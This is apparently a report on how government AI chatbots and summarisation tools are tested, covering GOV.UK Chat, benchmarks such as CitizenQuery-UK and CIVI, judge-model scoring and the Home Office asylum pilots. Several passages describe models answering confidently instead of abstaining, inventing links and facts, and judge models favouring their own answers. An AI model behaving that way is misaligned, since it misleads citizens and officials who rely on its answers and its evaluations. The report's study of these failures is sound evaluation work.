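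For the third question, the testers mentioned a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to repay their heating payment. The chatbot began its answer with "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But people must repay it through a charge if their total taxable income is over £35,000. Someone with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 of taxable rent has an income of £36,000 and would have to repay it.

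The chatbot then suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold and linked to the correct guidance. A marker who checked only for the right facts might therefore pass the answer, but would probably fail it if they also considered what a hurried reader would do next. The chatbot could have settled the matter by asking, "Do you have any other taxable income?" GOV.UK Chat can ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but the user's question looks clear to anyone who doesn't already know that other income counts.

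LITRG writes that its results suggested a lower accuracy than the official 90%, though its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. It does not report how many questions it asked or what share the chatbot got right. Two of the three answers it discusses were faulty, but it chose those three as illustrations, not at random. The test therefore can't establish an error rate for tax, but it does show that the tool can make serious mistakes on ordinary questions while using official guidance.

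### New Zealand's pilot

The New Zealand Government ran into similar problems with an assistant that searched 21 of its websites. Its staff tried seven language models, testing Gemini and Claude Sonnet more extensively. The assistant sometimes used outdated or less reliable pages when better ones were available, because nobody had set rules about which sources to prefer. GOV.UK Chat's re-ranking addresses this weakness. The assistant also gave some wrong answers with too much certainty and made up some links, even though it was supposed to use only the chosen websites.

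The automated tests used 104 questions from 15 agencies over four rounds. Content designers and subject experts wrote an ideal answer to each question. People then marked how complete the assistant's answers were. The New Zealand Government found this faster and more efficient than having a language model do it. A model marked only tone and plain language. Staff also interviewed 26 people and had 95 others try the assistant remotely.

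In the user research, 85% of participants said that the assistant was a more efficient way to find government information than their previous methods. This measures convenience and doesn't show whether the answers were correct. The published accounts don't give an overall accuracy figure. They report that better instructions improved the models' performance by between 77% and 115%, but without the starting scores it is hard to tell how good the answers became. An improvement of 100% could be a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

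During the pilot, the assistant's answers unexpectedly exposed duplicate, outdated and contradictory pages on agency websites. Correcting these pages would benefit everyone who uses the sites.

### Curated sources or the open web

GOV.UK Chat and the New Zealand assistant both search only official pages. Restricting sources in this way can leave more questions unanswered. An Icelandic study compared searching an expert archive with searching the open web. The web version answered the question in 91.5% of reviews, compared with only 48.5% for the archive version, which usually declined when it lacked material.

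Comparing accuracy across all the answers makes the archive look worse than it was, because reviewers often marked a refusal as a failure on other criteria too. Among answers that did address the question, Einarsson and colleagues found that 89% of the archive's and 85% of the web's were factually accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining the two sets of figures gives this estimate:

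| Per 100 reviews (rounded) | Curated archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, factually accurate | 43 | 78 |
| Answered, with a factual error | 5 | 14 |
| Did not answer the question | 52 | 9 |

With web search, many more people got a correct answer, but more also got a wrong one. Whether web search is better depends on how easily the 52 people without an answer can reach a knowledgeable official.

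A good answer could also rest on a poor source. Web answers with a source that a reviewer had flagged did not score significantly worse than other web answers on addressing the question, reading well or avoiding hallucinations. An agency that reviews only the text of answers will therefore miss many weak sources, so it needs to check the sources separately.

Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the 449 answers, and only 82 answers had more than one reviewer. The archive had nothing on events after 2013. An archive that experts keep up to date should have fewer gaps. GOV.UK Chat's 88% answer rate is consistent with that, but the rate excludes questions that the guidance does not cover, while the Icelandic figures include them.

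### From answers to transactions

GDS wants GOV.UK Chat to do more than give information. Its *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes experiments with simple transactions, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI assistant, and with passing users on to a department's own staff or digital services. In March 2026, GDS planned to start testing ways to offer the tool on the GOV.UK website later in the year. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published on 19 August, still describes an experimental tool in the app and reports no website release or public trial of transactions. The next improvement it mentions is help for people who don't know how to begin, especially those with little experience of AI.

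Malaysia has moved faster, after a bad start. In August 2025, it disabled the first chatbot in its MyGOV app on the day journalists found the chatbot giving nonsensical answers. SoyaCincau (2025), a Malaysian technology website, reported that when asked about a new cash payment and a petrol price due to start the following month, the chatbot replied that both had begun on 1 July 2022.

A year later, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo announced a new assistant, as The Star's *MyGOV gets AI agent to make government services easier, says Gobind* (2026) reports. It is meant to carry out tasks for people who authorise it, such as guiding them from checking a police fine to paying it. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Malaysia Tests Agentic AI on MyGOV to Help Complete Government Transactions* reports that the MyGOV app had more than 2.9 million users in July and offers 52 services from 19 agencies.

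In *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong*, Wong (2026) describes trying the test version that August. After he allowed it to use his identity number, it found his traffic fines, his passport's expiry date and a list of unclaimed money. It did less well with general questions. It wrongly replied that Malaysian passports were valid for only five years, although a 10-year passport had become available, and that a fuel subsidy did not cover diesel. It also named the wrong chief minister for one state. When he asked for the fee to renew a driving licence, it replied that the fee was not in its database and referred him to the road transport department.

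This was one journalist's test, but the difference between the two kinds of question makes sense. A search by identity number returns one person's current record, while an answer about passports in general depends on whether someone has added the latest announcement to the documents. If the only page retrieved describes a five-year passport, the model may conclude that no other kind exists. That answer might pass a check against the retrieved text, because nothing in the text contradicts it.

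Errors like this matter more once an assistant can act. Someone who reads that passports last only five years can still see the 10-year option on the application form. If the assistant fills in the form, it may choose five years for them.

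## How answers about public services are tested

GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy figure depends on which questions GDS chose, what it counted as correct, and who or what marked the answers. A benchmark sets all three in advance. It is a set of questions with a scoring rule, and usually reference answers, that testers can use to compare many models.

Chatbots reply to citizens in sentences, and two correct replies may share hardly any words, so a program can't mark them as easily as it marks a multiple-choice test. People mark such replies well but slowly, so testers often use one language model to score another's outputs, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark that the Open Data Institute (ODI) and its partners released in February 2026, marks thousands of answers this way.

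### Splitting an answer into claims

For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B write questions and answers from them. Each question comes with an invented person who might ask it, with an age, a region, an income and a level of digital skill. Because generated questions tend to be tidier than real ones, the team based the style on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit. This produced 22,066 questions with reference answers. The researchers tested seven models on 7,355 of these questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500.

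The scoring has three steps:

1. A small classifier looks for abstentions, which go no further. An answer with a disclaimer still counts as an answer.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, splits each remaining answer into short claims, or "atomic facts". It has already done the same to the reference answer.
3. The same small model compares each claim with the reference facts and marks it as supported or unsupported.

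If *K* is the number of facts in the reference, *K̂* the number of claims in the answer and *S* the number of supported claims, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{\hat K} \qquad \text{recall@}K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall@}K}{\text{precision} + \text{recall@}K} \qquad \Delta K = \hat K - K$$

F1@K is high only when both precision and recall are high. ΔK measures verbosity, the number of claims beyond those in the reference.

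The reference answer to the 72-year-old woman's question about the heating grant contains three facts: that she qualifies, the savings limit at her age and the deadline. A chatbot replies, "Yes. The limit from age 70 is $16,000, and your savings are below it. Attach form HG-4, signed by your doctor." The reference supports the first three of these five claims, but the chatbot invented the form and the doctor's signature. Precision is 3/5, or 0.6, recall is 3/3, or 1, and F1@K is 0.75. Verbosity is +2.

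The reply gets perfect recall even though it omits the deadline, because the formula counts the supported claims in the answer, not the reference facts it covers. Without the invented form, the reply would score a perfect 1, although its recall by GDS's measure would be two out of three. Majithia and colleagues chose F1@K partly to stop a model from raising its score by repeating one correct fact, but an answer that stated the savings limit in three ways would also score 1.

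### What 11 models scored

The table gives results without example answers, except in the last column, where the researchers first showed each model three examples.

| Model | Abstained | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Extra claims (ΔK) | Mean F1@K with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.4% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.84 |
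| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 11.8 | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 7.5 | 0.80 |
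| ChatGPT 4o | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8.5 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 0.80 |

The models almost never abstained, which is consistent with training that rewards guessing. The true abstention rates may be even lower than measured, because the classifier mislabels about 0.67% of valid answers as abstentions. Only Kimi K2's measured rate was clearly above 0.67%.

The medians are higher than the means because most answers score well and a minority score very badly. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, would have its mean of 0.81 if about one in six answers scored zero and the rest scored 0.96. In one bad answer cited in the ODI's announcement, Llama 3.1 8B said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. In another, Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start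 Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

Only five of the 11 models wrote less and became less accurate when given example answers, although the Open Data Institute says this of the models generally. Four others wrote more and scored higher, and the average score hardly changed. The formula may explain part of the drop in the five models' scores, since a shorter answer has fewer chances to reach *K* supported claims.

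### How far to trust the judge

Claude 4.5 Haiku's long answers should have lowered its precision. With perfect recall, an F1@K of 0.92 requires a precision of about 0.86. If each supported claim had to match a different fact in the reference, an answer with 16.6 extra claims could reach that precision only if the reference contained about 100 facts. Reference answers average 499 characters, which is too short for that many facts.

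The average verbosity and the median score may describe different answers, but that alone cannot explain such a large gap. Either the answers were very repetitive, or the judge accepted claims that were not in the reference. Majithia and colleagues found in a human check that the split claims rarely overlapped, so a lenient judge is the more likely explanation. They also report only "minor variance" between human and model judgements, without giving a rate of agreement.

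The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the models tested. It came third, ahead of every OpenAI model, and a larger model from the same family came second. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have favored its own answers. Dalerci and colleagues cite research which found that judge models can also favor longer answers and that the order of the answers can affect their judgments.

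A judge's mistakes also shrink the differences between tools. Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of the true claims and a share *b* of the false ones. If a share *p* of a tool's claims is true, the judge reports

$$m = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

If a judge accepts 98% of true claims (*a* = 0.98) and 30% of false ones (*b* = 0.30), a tool whose claims are 80% true scores 84.4% and one whose claims are 90% true scores 91.2%, so a 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 6.8-point difference in score. An agency can have its staff mark a sample of claims to estimate *a* and *b*, then use them to calculate *p*, the share of claims that are true, from a tool's score. This works only if *a* and *b* are the same for every tool, so a judge should not mark its own answers.

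The reference answers can be wrong too. Three people checked 100 of the 22,066 pairs twice. One published example is about an invented employer who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund and wants help from the tax office. The reference answer gives the typical wait as three weeks, "but" up to 10 days for people who provide bank details, which wrongly implies that 10 days is longer. A model that explained the waiting times correctly could lose marks for differing from the reference answer.

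### Multiple choice with web search

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, which avoids the problem of a lenient judge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions from 576 official web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia, split equally among federal, state or provincial, and local government. Two experts checked every question against its page and kept the 4,097 that both accepted, 94% of the total. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct. A model must pick all the correct options and no others to score, so choosing two of three correct options scores zero.

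Ten models answered the questions after up to three rounds of web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 78.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 45.5%. On a sample of 150 questions, five volunteers using a search engine averaged 92.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3%. The volunteers came from the researchers' networks and had no time limit, so a member of the public searching in a hurry on a phone might do worse.

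Models were less accurate on local questions (56.7% on average) than on federal ones (65.6%), perhaps because fewer pages mention local rules. DeepSeek V3.2 searched when answering nearly every question, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for only 13.5%. GPT-5.4 searched for 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones, and was slightly more accurate on the local ones.

To find out why models failed, Liu and colleagues reran every wrongly answered question with search switched off and the correct page supplied.

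| Failure | What happened | Average share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Search bypass | The model never searched | 34.5% |
| Retrieval failure | It searched but did not find the page | 37.6% |
| Grounding failure | It found the page and still answered wrongly | About 25% |
| Comprehension failure | It answered wrongly even with the page supplied | 2.3% to 4.8%, depending on the model |

Most errors therefore occurred when the model did not have the right page. The 72.1% total for the top two rows probably somewhat overstates how often poor searching was to blame, because a model that read the rule on another official page and misunderstood it would also count as a retrieval failure. But the small share of comprehension failures suggests that an agency should improve its search before paying for a more capable model.

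Accuracy rose by less than a point when the researchers searched for each question word for word and gave the model the top three results. It rose by 10 points on average when the model could choose its own searches. The single search covered the open web, so this doesn't show that an agency's own index of official pages would be useless.

Multiple-choice tests can understate or overstate how well a model would answer the public. One question was about when a child at secondary school still qualifies for Australia's Child Care Subsidy. Given the official page, GPT-5.4 correctly quoted both conditions (13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability), but then picked one wrong option and left out a right one. The test counts this as a failure, although a parent who read the quotation would have learned the rule. The format can also make questions easier, because citizens don't give the model eight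 options that include the answer.

### Conversations about food stamps

People also leave out facts that affect the answer. Propel, which makes an app for people on food stamps, warns in *Building a SNAP LLM eval* that testing only for strict accuracy could reward a model for refusing every eligibility question, because the user never supplies all the details. SNAP is the official name of the US food stamp program. Its rules are federal, but states, and in some places counties, administer them differently.

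Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a pilot benchmark of 30 SNAP questions. The answers came from federal rules and state guidance, and experts validated them. The scoring rubric covers factual accuracy, adherence to policy, completeness, safety and tone. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model, averaged about 40% without documents to consult. With only 30 questions, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points. The models did well on basic income limits but badly on recent changes in the law, differences between states and households with mixed immigration status.

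Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) has 459 SNAP scenarios and rubrics that policy experts validated. A program plays the applicant, so the model under test can ask follow-up questions as a caseworker would. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models are not yet reliable enough for benefits advice.

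Vals AI tested models with and without web search, and with and without follow-up questions, in two versions of the benchmark. Vals AI has archived the first version, from June 2026. These are Claude Opus 4.8's scores:

| Test conditions | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, no search | 53.1% | 36.6% |
| One reply with search | 58.9% | 40.6% |
| Conversation, no search | 58.5% | 60.9% |
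| Conversation with search | 62.1% | 68.1% |

In the first version of the test, follow-up questions and web search helped about equally. In version 1.1, follow-up questions raised the score by 24 points and search raised it by only four. An agency choosing whether to fund better search or better follow-up questions would have drawn different conclusions from the two versions, although the model was the same. The later result fits how benefits work, since nobody can settle a claim without knowing the household's income.

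### Tests for choosing a model

A public body has to consider more than accuracy, and MÖVE, the German benchmark, also covers energy use, providers' openness and political knowledge. Dalerci and colleagues ran 39 models on ten German datasets, whose tasks include summarising official documents and answering questions about a supplied text. They keep their own datasets private so that developers can't train on them. The best of these are small. One has 72 questions, so a score of 80% on it has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

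Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, report large differences between the models:

- **Energy.** The estimated use per request ranged from 0.65 to 40.6 watt-hours. For models whose size the provider keeps secret, the estimate relies on assumptions.
- **Openness.** Providers scored between 18 and 38 out of 42 for what they publish about their models. Training data and energy use were among the weakest areas.
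- **Party positions.** The researchers asked what 64 German parties had said about policy proposals at four elections. The best models were right 67.1% of the time, while always answering "agree" would have scored 47.5%.

DeepSeek R1, a very large Chinese model, tied with OpenAI's much smaller GPT-4o Mini on party positions. European models showed no advantage.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes Grip on LLMs, a framework for evaluating language models that Amsterdam's city government began by asking its staff what mattered to them. An advisory board of nine officials helped choose six dimensions: factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. The researchers also interviewed 18 employees, who found ordinary benchmark scores hard to interpret and said that raw numbers would tempt them to pick whichever model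 scored highest. The city therefore publishes ratings from 1 to 5 for factuality and honesty.

Honesty is on the list because board members preferred a model that indicates its limits to one that gives fluent but unreliable answers. The researchers wrote 530 Dutch prompts that a model cannot or should not simply answer, for example because the question has a false premise or leaves out necessary information. Three judge models then checked whether each reply acknowledged the problem. Of the more than 30 models tested, GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.43 for honesty.

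Every prompt in this test contained a problem, so GPT-5's score of 0.14 does not mean that it misleads 86% of ordinary users. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or reduced it to the minimum, which may have lowered GPT-5's score. Even so, an agency choosing on factuality alone would have picked the model least likely to tell citizens when their questions can't be answered as asked. Samson and colleagues recommend using the ratings to shortlist models, then testing those models on the actual task.

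### Whether benchmarks fit public administration

The tests described so far mostly assess answers. An AI agent also carries out tasks over several steps with little supervision, such as checking a claim and filling in a form. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used research on public administration to draw up criteria for testing agents. The right-hand column applies these criteria to the heating grant.

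| Criterion | What a test should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Link tasks so that later steps depend on earlier ones | A wrong age at step one leads to the wrong savings limit at step three |
| Realistic | Use real tasks and data in realistic proportions | Include blurred bank statements and missing pages |
| Specific to the public sector | Cover work that public bodies do, under their legal duties | Require a record of the reasons for refusing a claim |
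| Cost | Report what each task costs to run | Compare the price per claim |
| Fairness | Compare results between groups of people | Check whether claims written in poor English fail more often |

The case for linked steps comes partly from past failures. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and on MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims. That research found that people had focused on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

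The researchers then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check about 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks against the criteria, and none met all of them. Only 1.9% reported any measure of fairness, 20.7% reported cost, and one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, and they covered subjects such as court proceedings and logistics, not benefits.

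This survey also used a model as judge, and the researchers measured how well it agreed with people. They labelled 54 papers by hand and used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model and the people agreed well on whether a benchmark was specific to the public sector (0.79) but poorly on whether it was process-based (0.29). The model labelled benchmarks as process-based about three times as often as the people did. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that a lenient judge makes their negative finding safer. That holds for most of the criteria, but the model was stricter than the people on public-sector relevance and cost, so it may have missed a few suitable papers. The overall conclusion is unlikely to change, because so few papers report fairness.

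Benchmarks for public services meet some of the criteria. *Public Benefits Bench* uses realistic conversations and reports costs, but its published results do not compare groups of applicants. Grip on LLMs measures cost and bias but does not test linked steps. CitizenQuery-UK pairs every question with an invented person, which would allow a comparison by age or region, but Majithia and colleagues do not publish that comparison.

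Agencies have to choose a model even if no perfect test exists. Dalerci and colleagues report from their work with German public bodies that media coverage and a provider's nationality often drive the choice. The results on party positions suggest that both are poor guides. Newer models don't always score higher either. On *Public Benefits Bench*, Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by six points, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-6.1 Sol by seven. Nor does a high price guarantee a good result. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 67.6% at $0.03 per test, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5% at $8.85.

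An imperfect test is better than reputation for ruling out weak models. It is much weaker evidence that a model can handle claims unsupervised, because single questions don't test the linked steps involved in a claim. Rystrøm and colleagues present their criteria as a measure of how much an agency can learn from a benchmark, and recommend treating each unmet criterion as a limit on where the score applies.

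### From a fixed test to a live service

A model's score on some questions is a good guide to its score on more questions of the same kind. In CIVI, the models' scores on the volunteers' 150 questions differed from their scores on all 4,097 by 1.8 points on average. The models also ranked in almost the same order across three runs on the same 410 questions. An agency can therefore use a fixed set of questions to compare two versions of its tool, or to find subjects in which the tool is weak. Vals AI found that the strongest and weakest models tended to struggle with the same stages of a SNAP claim, so those stages probably need extra checks whichever model an agency buys.

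Scores on one kind of test poorly predict scores on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average of the 11 models on CitizenQuery-UK but came last of ten in CIVI. The tests differed in country, questions, competing models and scoring. CitizenQuery-UK's formula let long answers score well, while CIVI gave no credit for an answer with one option too many.

The mix of questions matters as well. If *w*ⱼ is the share of live questions of type *j*, and *a*ⱼ is the tool's accuracy on that type, its accuracy in service is

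$$A = \sum_j w_j\, a_j$$

Suppose a tool answers 95% of simple questions and 60% of complicated ones correctly. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 77.5%. If 90% of the people who write in have simple questions, it answers 91.5% correctly in use. If most people with simple questions find the answer on the website, and 70% of the remaining questions are complicated, the figure is 70.5%. CitizenQuery-UK takes nine questions from every page, however many people read it, so its average reflects the layout of GOV.UK more than what citizens ask. An agency can correct for this by sorting its own past questions by type and weighting the tool's score on each type by that type's share of the total.

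Such a correction does not help when people leave out information. CitizenQuery-UK's question writer had instructions to ask only about definite information, and the tested models received the invented person's age, region and income with each question. A test like this does not cover cases like the pensioner in the tax charity's test of GOV.UK Chat, who did not mention her rental income. An accuracy score also does not show whether people will act correctly on what they read. Trials such as the one in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) examine this directly by measuring how a chatbot's accuracy affects caseworkers' accuracy.

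Reference answers also go out of date. If the heating grant's limit for people over 70 rises from $16,000 to $16,500 and nobody updates the test, a tool will lose a mark for giving the new limit but not for giving the old one. Majithia and colleagues expected their answers to start going out of date almost as soon as they released them, and are developing a way to update them regularly. An agency with its own test can link each question to the page its answer came from, and have staff review the question whenever that page changes.

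## Tools that summarise and draft for officials

A test of question answering can list the facts that a correct reply needs, because the question determines what is relevant. A request to summarise a 50-page interview gives much less guidance about what matters, so the model has to choose which facts to keep. An official who reads only the summary can't see what it left out.

### How summaries go wrong

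If an asylum interview contains 200 facts and the summary has room for 40, even an excellent summary leaves out 80% of the facts. A tester therefore can't judge the summary by its recall, the share of facts it includes, until someone has marked which facts matter. Which facts matter can change as the case develops. If the applicant later submits a police record from 2019, a remark on page 31 about an arrest that year becomes important, although there was little to suggest this when the model wrote the summary.

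Summaries can also distort the facts they keep. These examples come from a hypothetical interview.

| Error | What the man said | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Police held him in 2019 and again in 2022 | "Police held him in 2022." |
| Lost uncertainty | He thinks his attackers were police officers | "Police officers attacked him." |
| Wrong person | His brother belonged to a banned party | "He belonged to a banned party." |
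| Lost contradiction | He first dated the attack to March, then to May | "The attack took place in May." |
| Invention | He did not mention a doctor | "A doctor treated his injuries." |

The lost contradiction could help the man if the official overlooks a real weakness in his account. It could also harm him if the official finds the other date later and never asks him about a slip he could have explained.

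Most of these errors are easy to confirm once someone finds the right passage, so references to the transcript help a lot, but an official can find omissions only by reading the whole transcript. Reinforcement learning from human feedback probably does little to reduce omissions, since a rater who compares two summaries without reading the full document can't tell what they leave out.

### The Home Office pilots

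The Home Office tested two tools on real asylum cases in 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other, a chat-based search assistant, finds and summarises official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had each tool with others who did not.

| | Case summarisation | Policy search |
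|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 of 60 | 39 of 50 |

The summarisation tool saved 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, so a review took about 72 minutes without it and 49 with it. The policy search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office chose offices based on availability rather than using a representative sample.

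The summaries did not include references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these out to keep the pilot technically simpler, and some caseworkers said that the tool saved them little time as a result. Even with references, checking takes time. If a summary makes 40 statements and each takes 30 seconds to check, the caseworker spends 20 of the 23 minutes saved on checking.

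The policy search tool gave references, but caseworkers still had to open the full country notes. They reported that it provided enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the notes accurately. Only 54% said they would keep using it, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes themselves.

The Home Office also had reviewers assess a sample of decisions from each pilot. Similar shares of decisions met its quality standard with and without the tools, and the reviewers did not link any failure to the summaries. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions they assessed. The result cannot show how a faulty summary affects a decision, because specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty.

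### What the 9% measures

Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked them all and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled the cases with withdrawn summaries in the usual way. The Home Office does not give the total number of summaries, but if the 334 logged cases were all those whose summaries passed, the specialists withdrew about 33 of 367.

The figure counts whole summaries, so one with a single wrong date counts the same as one with ten serious omissions. It includes only the faults that the specialists noticed and considered serious enough to act on. The evaluation doesn't separate inaccurate summaries from incomplete ones or describe the standard the specialists applied.

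The true rate of faulty summaries was therefore probably higher. If the specialists found a share *s* of the faulty summaries and withdrew no good ones, then

$$\text{faulty at first} = \frac{0.09}{s} \qquad \text{faulty among those passed on} = \frac{0.09/s - 0.09}{0.91}$$

If they found 80% of the faulty summaries, about 11% of all summaries were faulty to begin with, and 2.5% of those that reached caseworkers were still faulty. If they found 60%, the figures are 15% and 6.6%.

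If specialists don't check the summaries, every faulty one reaches caseworkers, or at least 90 in every 1,000 at the pilot's rate. A caseworker who receives 20 summaries has an 85% chance of getting at least one that specialists would have withdrawn (1 − 0.91²⁰). A better model or better instructions may have lowered the rate since 2024, but confirming that would require another check.

The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which matches six of the 26 survey respondents. With so few responses, the share among all users could plausibly be from about 10% to 40%. These users had seen only summaries that the specialists had approved. Only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information, although 65% wanted to keep using the tool.

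### The 2026 roll-out

The Home Office fully rolled out policy search in July 2025, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London. The briefing reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, first released in 2024.

On 20 April 2026, the Home Office minister Alex Norris answered a parliamentary question about the tools' error rates (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% and added that the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use, though it went into use a week later.

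Another question was how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his reply of 28 April, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. Subject experts continue to test the policy search tool, and caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox. The Home Office was still setting out a similar approach for summaries. Norris did not mention specialists screening each summary.

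The rule offers real protection because a caseworker who reads the whole transcript can notice an omission. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original material. A caseworker might read the transcript in the morning, write the decision from the summary in the afternoon and never compare the two.

The rule also makes the time saved harder to interpret. Caseworkers said that the summary refreshed their memory and helped them understand the basis of a claim. If it only spares them a second reading, they can save 23 minutes and still read everything once. If they read the transcript less carefully because they have a summary, they save time but are less likely to catch the summary's errors. The pilot did not measure which happened. Interviewees denied that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people do not always notice such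 influence.

The quality checks may also miss the problem. One criterion is whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted, but a caseworker could do that and still copy a wrong date from the summary.

Applicants are well placed to spot an error in an account of their own lives. But Alsherif and Deen, whose organisation has published a legal opinion that the tools are probably unlawful, report that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tools and that applicants can't see or correct the summaries. Showing them the summaries would take time and often require an interpreter. Specialists could instead keep checking a random sample, which would take less work. A sample of 300 summaries would let them estimate an error rate of around 9% to within about three percentage points.

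### The cross-government Copilot trial

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with 20,000 government employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

That figure comes from a survey with 7,115 responses. Participants picked a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers counted the top range as 60 minutes, took the midpoint of each of the others and averaged the results. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

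Survey respondents could not report losing time with Copilot, because the lowest answer was "none or less than 5 minutes". They were also probably keener on it than the average participant. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot at all, whereas for most of the trial about 20% of people with a licence had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't respond saved no time, the average saving falls from 26 minutes to about nine. The true figure is likely to be between the two.

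The trial did not test whether Copilot's output was correct. Some users worried about wrong information, and others found that Copilot struggled with nuanced material or contrasting opinions. Even so, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

### The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences, but ran its own evaluation. It gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), draws on 300 diaries in which staff recorded each task they did with Copilot during one week, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

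The evaluators then asked whether the official had used the output and whether she would have done the task without Copilot. If either answer was no, they counted all the time spent as a loss. For example, if an official spends half an hour using Copilot to produce an image that would have taken two hours by hand, the unadjusted saving is 1.5 hours. If she made the image only because she had Copilot, the adjusted saving is minus half an hour.

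| Task | Average hours saved, unadjusted | Average hours saved, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The adjustment can undervalue new tasks, since an extra image may make a report clearer. But without it, an official could appear to save more time by producing things that nobody needs.

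The evaluators also watched 11 officials carry out set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with / without Copilot | Accuracy with / without Copilot | Quality with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of two reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
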